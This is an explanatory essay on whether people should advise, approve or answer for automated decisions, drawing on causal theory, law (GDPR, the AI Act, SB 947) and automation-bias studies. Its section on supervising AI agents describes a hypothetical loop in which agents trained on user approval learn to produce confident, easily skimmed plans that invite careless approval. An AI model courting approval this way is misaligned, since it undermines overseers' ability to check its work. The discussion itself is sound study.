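Those returns are roughly proportional because advice adds the same 30 percentage points at either hormone level, so the system cannot identify the visits at which it most needs help. Consulting the physician selectively may work better in other settings. If her choice mattered only when the hormone level was high, the hospital could consult her only then and keep the whole gain. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, which did best when it sent only its uncertain cases to people.

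Bareinboim and colleagues suggest a self-driving car that may ask its driver for input during at most 10% of the journey. In their model, the driver has an intention ready whenever the car asks, but a real driver who has spent the rest of the journey reading might not have one.

### What this adds to common sense

More information can never hurt someone who uses it perfectly, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help. The first theorem is a case of this fact, as Zhang and Bareinboim recognized in 2018 when they wrote that the advantage "follows from having access to additional information". This raises the question of whether there is anything here that a statistician wouldn't have accepted immediately.

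There is a case for keeping people as a source of information, though it is more limited than the word "theorem" may suggest. In the clinic example, the system already has a complete account of the treatments, but it still gains from the physician at every visit because the physician supplies a fact about that day's patient that no amount of training can provide. Much research on human feedback instead treats people as teachers who show a machine how to do a task and are no longer needed once it has learned.

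The clinic example also shows that a person's decisions can be bad and still contain useful information. A physician who is reliably wrong does worse than chance, but her decisions are as informative as those of a physician who is reliably right, provided that the system has worked out which she is. A physician who chose at random would get better results but would be useless as an adviser.

Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with a casino example. Gamblers choose between two machines, and hidden factors, including how drunk they are, influence their choice. The machine a gambler is inclined to play pays out 15% of the time, while the other would pay out 45% of the time. He could triple his winnings by going against his inclination, even without knowing what caused it.

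Another example is about a shop manager who decides when to restock, and there too the best rule is always to do the opposite of what the manager intends. These examples show that a person's intentions can be useful to know even when the person decides badly. Since the examples are all invented, they can't show how often real people are worth consulting.

Zhang and Bareinboim argue that standard methods can treat the physician's choice as one more column in the data only under certain conditions. In their clinic example, today's hormone level and today's intended choice contain all the useful information in the record. If mood and wealth also influenced today's hormone reading, the physician's earlier choices could still contain useful information about the patient, and a method that used only today's facts could miss the best rule.

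A patient has a hormone level no matter who makes the decision, but once the system is prescribing, the physician's intended choice exists only if somebody asks her for it, so the hospital has to ask her at every visit. Bareinboim and colleagues propose interrupting a person just before they act and recording what they were about to do. If the person has changed their mind several times, only the last intention counts.

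### Adviser or final authority

The theorem supports keeping the physician as an input to the decision, but not letting her make it. In the clinic, patients with a low hormone level do well 25% of the time if she decides, 55% if the hospital removes her, and 85% if the system asks what she would do and then makes the decision itself.

Oversight rules often make people approvers instead of sources of information. Suppose the hospital makes her an approver, and she refuses any prescription she wouldn't have written herself. However well the system uses her information, patients will get the treatments she prefers, and the success rate will return to 25%.

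The ranking depends on her being a bad prescriber. If she picked the better treatment in every row, she would succeed 85% of the time on her own, and the best system would copy her, so letting her make the final decision would not lower the success rate. In general, a system that makes the best use of her choice does at least as well as she does alone, because it can always copy her.

That comparison is a little unfair to her, because it sets an ideal system against an actual human. An ideal physician who combined the system's recommendation perfectly with everything she had noticed would do at least as well as any system that receives only her choice. Trials are needed to find out whether real people do this well. Zhang and Bareinboim do not study a physician who sees a recommendation before deciding.

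### Goals, costs and habits

The 2022 paper assumes that the human and the system share a goal. The proof uses only the physician's choice, so it would work whatever her motive. But "better" in the theorem means a higher score on whatever the system measures. If she withholds the drug because a patient dreads its side effects, and the health score omits them, a system that overrules her will raise the score and may make the patient's life worse. She would also have a reason to misreport what she intends.

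The theorem also doesn't account for the time it takes to give advice. A budget limits how often the system can ask, but not whether each consultation is worth a physician's time. In the clinic, ten consultations produce three more good results on average. That would be well worth the time for a serious illness, but not for a mild rash. Where advice changes few decisions, the theorem would still hold, but the hospital would be right to ignore it.

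The assumption I would trust least, if a hospital asked, is missing from both of those: that the physician's habits stay the same. 

The system's rule of doing the opposite works only while she keeps making the same mistakes and reporting them honestly. At a low hormone level, several things could go wrong:

- She realises that the system always does the opposite, and names the treatment she doesn't want. Patients then get the one she does want, and success falls from 85% to 25%.
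- She stops thinking about the question and answers at random. Success falls to 55%, the same as without her.
- She takes a course and becomes an excellent prescriber. The system goes on doing the opposite, and success falls to 25% until somebody updates its rule.

Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, raise a similar worry about treatment that continues over time. A physician who can't enforce her choice has little incentive to state it, or even to think about it. If the system has repeatedly overruled her, her answers may become even less reliable. People may therefore need some authority to keep giving useful advice, which makes it harder to separate the roles of adviser and authority.

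Laurendeau and colleagues' solution is to let the physician make the decisions at first. Her choices take effect, so she has every reason to make them carefully. At some point, which can differ between patients, the system takes over and makes all later decisions. It uses the medical record, her earlier choices and what she intended at the moment of the switch, and it never has to ask her again. They prove that the best rule of this type does at least as well on average as either the physician alone or the best system that uses only the record. A system that could obtain her honest intention at every visit would do at least as well as this rule, but the hospital would have to ask her each time.

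This arrangement suits illnesses in which the patient's record becomes more complete over time. Early in treatment, a physician may notice frailty or hear an informal complaint that nobody enters in the database. Later, test results and responses to treatment capture more of the information she relied on. In childhood leukaemia, physicians adjust the first phase of chemotherapy partly on unrecorded information. A test at the end of that phase measures how much cancer remains, and the result helps determine the next treatment.

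Laurendeau and colleagues also cite a 1998 trial of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Physicians chose the doses for 79% of the patients in the computer group during the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for clinicians to trust it. After that, the group's clotting measurements stayed closer to target than those of patients whose physicians chose the doses throughout. This is encouraging for handing dosing over from physicians to a computer, but the trial had no group that the computer dosed from the first day, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians' three weeks helped.

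### Better sensors

The hospital needs the physician's choice only because its system doesn't receive mood and wealth. If it recorded both, her choices would depend on nothing hidden, and by the second theorem the hospital could remove her without loss. Zhang and Bareinboim's earlier paper used a system with access to both facts as a benchmark. According to the table for a low hormone level, such a system could succeed 85% of the time on a single visit by picking the better treatment in each row. The hospital's system achieves the same rate by doing the opposite of what the physician intends.

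The tie is specific to this example. A choice between two treatments can convey only a yes or a no, which is all the system needs here. In general, a physician who has noticed five things about a patient still writes one prescription, and a system that received all five could do better. The hospital might therefore benefit from asking her what she has noticed, as well as what she would prescribe.

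Laurendeau and colleagues mention that doctors pick up visual and auditory cues from patients that are hard to encode in a dataset. A physician's prescription can reflect these cues even when she couldn't list them, which is probably the best reason to ask for her intended choice. This reason could weaken as cameras and microphones pick up more of what she sees and hears.

The argument is weaker when the adviser is another program. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that a program's interface defines its possible inputs. The causes of the program's choices are therefore unlikely to be hidden from a system with access to it, whereas people can be unaware of what influences their own choices.

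In Zhang and Bareinboim's clinic example, privacy stands in the way of better sensors, but asking the physician also reveals some private information. If she withholds the drug at a low hormone level, the patient must be either cheerful and wealthy or gloomy and poor. Anyone who sees that choice and already knows that the patient is poor can infer that the patient is gloomy.

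## The case for keeping a person who answers for the decision

Suppose the court's bail software is right more often than any judge, but it jails a defendant who would have returned to court, and he loses his job as a result. He may reasonably ask who did this to him, why, and whether anybody thought about how a month in jail would affect him.

People who would keep a human judge for the sake of the person being judged don't need her to be more accurate than the software or to have information it lacks. They argue that somebody must be answerable when a decision wrongs a person, that whoever decides owes that person reasons and a hearing, and that some decisions should be made by someone who can grasp what is at stake. Each of these claims requires something different of the judge.

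### Someone to answer for it

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't predict, so neither of them can fairly be blamed, and blaming the machine is pointless. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought society would have to give up such machines or live with it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow used similar reasoning to conclude that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon.

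Keeping the judge seems to be one way to close the responsibility gap, because she made the ruling, but someone can be responsible without sitting on every case. Manufacturers already pay for defective products, and employers for wrongs their staff commit at work, often when they are not at fault themselves. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people to account are varied enough to cover learning machines too. On this view, a county could buy the software, remove the judge and promise to compensate anyone it wrongly jails.

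A county that promised to compensate defendants it jailed needlessly would struggle to identify them, since nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Even where the victims of a decision are easy to find, paying them doesn't make anyone answer to them. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which each of the many officials who contribute to a decision can blame another. In an automated bail decision, the vendor can blame the county's risk threshold, and the county can blame the vendor's data. It is harder for a judge who signed the order to shift the blame.

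The person who answers for an automated decision may not deserve the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system that she barely controls. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions that would make the blame fairer. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

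A reviewer who sees a score and a button may fail the second condition, while the official who chose the system and set its threshold could meet it. The demand for answerability therefore strongly supports having a named official who understands the system, but only weakly supports having a human look at every case.

### Reasons and a hearing

Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system by the time the lawyer Danielle Citron wrote *Technological Due Process* (2008). People lost benefits under rules that no legislature had passed, and they had no way of finding this out. Citron wanted such systems to record the rules behind each decision, and she wanted hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output.

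An explanation helps in a case like that because people can't correct a mistake they can't see. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases a broader argument on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know how institutions decide so that they can plan around the rules beforehand and challenge the result afterwards. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a reason for hearings that would hold even if no mistakes occurred. He wrote in 2011 that a court deciding about a person is in a different position from an official deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a view of her own situation and a hearing takes that view seriously.

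Aziz Huq opposes this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that human decision-makers are opaque too, and that the reasons they give may have little to do with why they decided as they did. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Burgess's parole formula supports him to some extent, because a prisoner could read the list of factors and see how he scored on each, which is more than the prison psychiatrists could have offered him.

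One reply is that reasons bind the person who gives them, whether or not they were her real motive. Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason commits a person to deciding similar cases the same way. If a judge says she jailed a man because he had missed two earlier court dates, the next defendant with two missed dates can hold her to that reason. Software that applies a published rule is bound even more tightly, but it can't easily recognise when a defendant raises something the rule left out, such as a hospital stay on the day he missed court. Somebody has to be able to hear that and act on it. This is a good argument for allowing appeals to a human, but it doesn't settle whether a human should make the first decision.

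### Someone who knows what jail is

The remaining argument is that a decision-maker needs qualities that software lacks. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A judge or juror decides knowing that they could one day be the defendant, which software could never be, however accurate it becomes. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser similarly argued in 2015 that even an autonomous weapon that always did the right thing would not be doing it for the right reasons. They compared it with a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so from bad motives.

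The obvious objection is that keeping judges harms some defendants. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, New York jailed far fewer people, with no more missed court dates, when a formula replaced the judges' decisions. If even a small part of that gain is real, keeping the judges means jailing more people so that someone who understands jail makes the decision. Many of those people would presumably prefer the formula. It is also unclear how much understanding a judge brings to a hearing that lasts a few minutes and concerns a life quite unlike her own.

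Defenders can reply by narrowing the claim. Deciding whether a defendant will turn up in court is largely a matter of prediction, and it is hard to see why prediction should need empathy. A criminal sentence also condemns somebody, and condemnation may be meaningless if it comes from something that can't understand wrongdoing. Taking a child away from its parents might be like sentencing in this respect. The narrower claim is plausible, but it covers few of the decisions that lenders, employers and hospitals want to automate.

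### The European rule on automated decisions

Legislators have drawn on all of these arguments without always separating them. The best-known result is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

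The article doesn't define how much a human must do for a decision to stop being solely automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalized in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture doesn't count. But neither the article nor the guidelines requires a company to show that its reviewers improve the decisions.

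The largest penalty under this rule came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Some drivers lost access for suspected fraud and others for poor customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, gives two grounds for the fine. Human intervention was completely absent, and a driver with a blocked account can't earn. Neither ground depends on whether the software was wrong about the drivers. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that Uber says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

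### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations split the work, with one company producing a score and another company's employee making the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement involving SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

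The Court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score was produced and SCHUFA, which did know, would not count as having made a decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

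This ruling makes the loan officer's influence a legal question. If he nearly always follows the score, his presence doesn't take the case outside Article 22. The judges set no percentage and left national courts to decide what counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement is also imperfect evidence, because an officer who checked each file himself and agreed with most of the scores would produce the same figures as one who never looked.

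In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. One acceptable method would be to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual question, which someone who has the scoring program can answer by running it again with different inputs.

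### An amendment that has not passed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text lists when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that this moves away from a general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) described the change similarly.

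The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it had apparently been dropped from their first compromise. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date on its *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary of that position, Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none on automated decisions. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament has settled its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

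### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, credit and the courts. It requires their makers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking;
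- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who monitors the system and can step in could meet this requirement, so the Act doesn't require a human to approve each decision. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions.

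The Act uses the word "effectively" but does not require anyone to measure the effect of oversight. The closest requirement is in Article 9, under which makers must test their systems to find the most suitable ways of managing risk. A maker could use that testing to compare decisions with and without an overseer, but it doesn't have to. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply, or even who the overseer is.

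The AI part of the omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed these duties. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* covers the deal behind it. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, which probably include a hospital's prescribing software.

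### Britain loosens the rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, an organisation may generally let a system make a significant decision alone, but it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention when they ask. A stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which a system may make alone only under narrow conditions.

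The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. Here too, the human who intervenes must be able to change the result, but nobody has to show that the changes are improvements. The British reform fits the hearing argument fairly well, but it largely abandons the idea that a human should decide first, because for most decisions a person becomes involved only if the individual objects.

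### California's rule on firing

California took the opposite approach with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The worker must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output.

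The corroboration could be weak. The human may use personnel files, witness interviews or a manager's evaluations, but may also simply use the data that went into the system. If software recommends firing a driver for low customer ratings, a manager who opens the file and sees those ratings has arguably corroborated the recommendation, though he has learned nothing that the software hadn't already counted. An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

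The statute also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes, so courts will have to define it. Once somebody shows that an employer used a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can seek more in court. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, as the bill's successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that protects its members from algorithmic management in some other way.

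Newsom had vetoed a bill of the same name in 2025, partly because of what he called its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Supporters of the 2026 version spoke mostly of control and dignity. In a statement from his office, Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that AI must remain a tool that humans control, and the bill's union sponsor appealed to the dignity of work. Neither offered evidence that managers fire people more accurately than automated systems do, and the statute doesn't require employers to provide any.

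On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The four regimes differ most in what they offer the person on the receiving end:

| Rule | Must a human act before the decision takes effect? | Explanation | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
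| EU, GDPR | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| EU, AI Act | No, but someone must be able to oversee and stop the system | Yes, for certain decisions | No |
| UK, 2025 Act | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| California, SB 947 | Yes, for firing and discipline | Only a description of the worker's own data | No |

California guarantees a fired worker that a human looked at her case, but doesn't give her the right to present her side to that person.

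In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence and that the judge named other factors that independently supported it. This second condition is stricter than California's corroboration requirement, because a judge can't meet it by citing the score, but it still doesn't require evidence that judges improve on the score.

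### If the person changes nothing

Suppose the county finds from its records that the judge who reviews the software's bail decisions changed none of them in 10,000 cases. Removing her would have left every outcome the same. Would that weaken the case for keeping her?

It depends on why she changed nothing. The software may have made no mistakes that she could have caught. She may have studied each file and reached the same conclusion on her own. Or she may sign whatever appears on the screen, as many reviewers are inclined to do. The records look identical in all three cases, but the county could tell them apart. It could slip 50 plainly wrong recommendations into her queue, with someone ready to stop them from taking effect, and count how many she rejects. It could also ask for her ruling before she sees the software's recommendation.

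If she approves all 50, she has no control over the decisions in the sense Matthias required, and blaming her for a bad one would make her a crumple zone. The county would then have to find someone else to answer for the decisions, probably the official who approved the system. If she rejects most of them, the original finding does little harm to her standing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if something else would have caused the same result without her. A judge who reads the file and decides to jail a man is answerable for that decision, even though the software would have jailed him anyway.

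The right to a hearing is about whether the decision depends on what the defendant says. A hearing can respect him even if his arguments are too weak to change the result, but not if nothing he might have said would have changed it. American constitutional law already gives some weight to whether a hearing can affect the decision. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts deciding whether to require an extra procedure, such as a hearing, have weighed the risk of a mistaken decision without it and the probable value of adding it. Solid evidence that hearings correct no mistakes would weaken a claim to one under that test, though Waldron could still object that the test undervalues being heard.

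The claim that some decisions need a person who understands them is the hardest to test with evidence, because it doesn't depend on that person improving outcomes. But evidence can still show that a particular arrangement fails to meet this need. If a reviewer's understanding has no influence on whether she signs, then nobody who understands what jail means has made the decision. Comparing outcomes can also show how many needless detentions or missed court dates result from keeping her, and people who value the principle may still object if those numbers are high enough.

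Showing that the human changes nothing can lead to more legal regulation instead of less. After SCHUFA, a lender whose staff almost never depart from a score has good reason to think that Article 22 applies to the score. A Californian employer whose managers have never rejected one of a system's recommendations will find it hard to show that it didn't primarily rely on the system. The employer would then need a human to corroborate each firing, but it could comply for years without the human ever stopping one.

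## The case that a human reviewer is not a safeguard by itself

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that reviewers who approve every decision do damage, because officials adopt bad software on the assurance that a human will review its decisions. A manager who confirms every firing may therefore do harm, even if his role looks like a harmless formality.

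Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Policymakers rarely offered evidence that people could oversee algorithms effectively. When they did mention research in official guidance, they usually expressed doubt that people could.

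Green argues that these rules require oversight that people can't provide. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks those staff to spot the software's mistakes. Judging a prediction whose basis you can't see is harder than making one yourself. He also argues that the promise of human review stops people from asking whether the software is fit to use, so courts and legislatures accept systems they would not have allowed to act alone.

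Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin court worried that risk scores might be biased, but answered that judges could overrule them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks why a court would want a score that doesn't change sentences, since it can't improve them either.

Green's second claim is harder to prove than his first. He shows that officials cite human review when they defend their software, but not that they would have dropped the software if they couldn't cite it.

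### When a second look adds errors

Some simple arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose a system chooses between two actions and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer reverses a share *c* of its wrong choices and, by mistake, a share *f* of its right ones. After her review, the error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

which is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong choice as a right one. A reviewer who mistakenly reverses 3% of the right choices would have to catch over 57% of the wrong ones just to break even. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer adds errors even if she catches every one of the system's.

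This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and a hospital that considered one kind much worse would set a different threshold. A reviewer who approves everything has *c* = *f* = 0, so any harm she does is the kind described in Green's second argument.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Half also had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they did so in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

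Experts do better than students, but by less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
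|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Comparing people given good advice with people given bad advice can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, also measured how clinicians did with no advice. The 457 clinicians diagnosed invented cases of breathing failure and were right 73% of the time unaided. Advice from a standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. So the biased advice caused mistakes the clinicians wouldn't have made alone.

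People also err by overriding too much. Green cites evidence that American judges often jail defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing, and that they are harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. London police officers, by contrast, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. A rule that only requires more overrides might therefore replace too much deference with too much overriding.

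### Busy reviewers and rusty ones

Experimenters plant many errors to have enough to count, but a system good enough to deploy makes few, and rare errors are easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

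A heavy workload can instead make people ignore the software. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that each extra computer reminder during a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The machine takes over the routine work, so the operator gets less practice but is still expected to step in when something unusual and difficult happens.

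*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish clinics before and after they introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they used the tool for some patients but not others, the rate fell to 22.4% among patients they examined without it. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or caseload could explain part of the fall.

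Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the assisted group scored about 50% and the others about 67%. Someone who learns a job this way will be less able to check the assistant's work later.

### Supervising AI agents

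Agents give a human reviewer more to check. An agent is a program that carries out a chain of actions on its own, such as editing files or making payments, and it may ask its user to approve some of them. The user has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning and tool calls, which it generates faster than a person can read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this kind of supervision weakens the abilities it depends on.

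They argue this from other people's studies and ran no experiment of their own. Some closely relevant evidence shows that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to treat the agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other studies they cite show that people take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also rely on developers' own reports of boredom and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

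Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work. It makes it plausible that reviewers lose skill, but doesn't show that reviewing causes the loss or how quickly it happens.

They also describe a hypothetical feedback loop. Developers often train agents on signals of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

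*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action of a long-running agent. It proposes that people decide at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and that operators relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable. This saves reviewers' attention for the decisions that need it. But the remaining errors will be rare, and the people meant to catch them will by then have had less practice.

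### The person nearest the accident

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea in its title from accidents like this and the press coverage of them. The pilots did make mistakes, but automation had deprived them of practice and then returned control to them when the speed sensors failed.

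An operator can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention, but prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company.

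Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and the department disciplined the officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Agencies can praise the software when things go well and blame the reviewer when they don't. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that many failures in these arrangements are outside the human's control, and that laws that overlook this encourage scapegoating.

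Crootof and colleagues argue that legislators keep adding reviewers because they fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers used to make of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Software is consistent but rigid, while people are flexible but erratic, so legislators put a person next to the software and expect both consistency and flexibility. But people behave differently once they have software to rely on. The combination can fail in ways that neither would alone, for example when the software is designed to leave a check to the person, who assumes the software has done it.

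### The nH Predict dispute

A lawsuit over American nursing-home care depends on whether people really made the decisions that an insurer had promised they would make. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, privately run versions of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. In July 2019, naviHealth began managing the insurer's coverage of care after hospital stays, and UnitedHealth bought the company the following year. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict. According to Medical Economics' *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million other patients, then predicts how much care the patient will need.

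In its answer to the suit, UnitedHealth Group (2026) admits the basic facts of one patient's case. Gene Lokken, who had one of its plans, entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022, and his records show a fractured leg and ankle. He was having physical therapy in early July. The plan then refused to keep paying, appeals on his behalf followed, and the plan did not cover the care he received after the refusal. He has since died.

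The rest is in dispute. Lokken's estate sued in November 2023, alleging in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2023) that the company overrode patients' own doctors with a model it knew had a 90% error rate, and that it counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. Healthcare Finance News reports that the suit drew on an investigation by the news site STAT, which suggested that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the length nH Predict gave. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage and that the suit has no merit.

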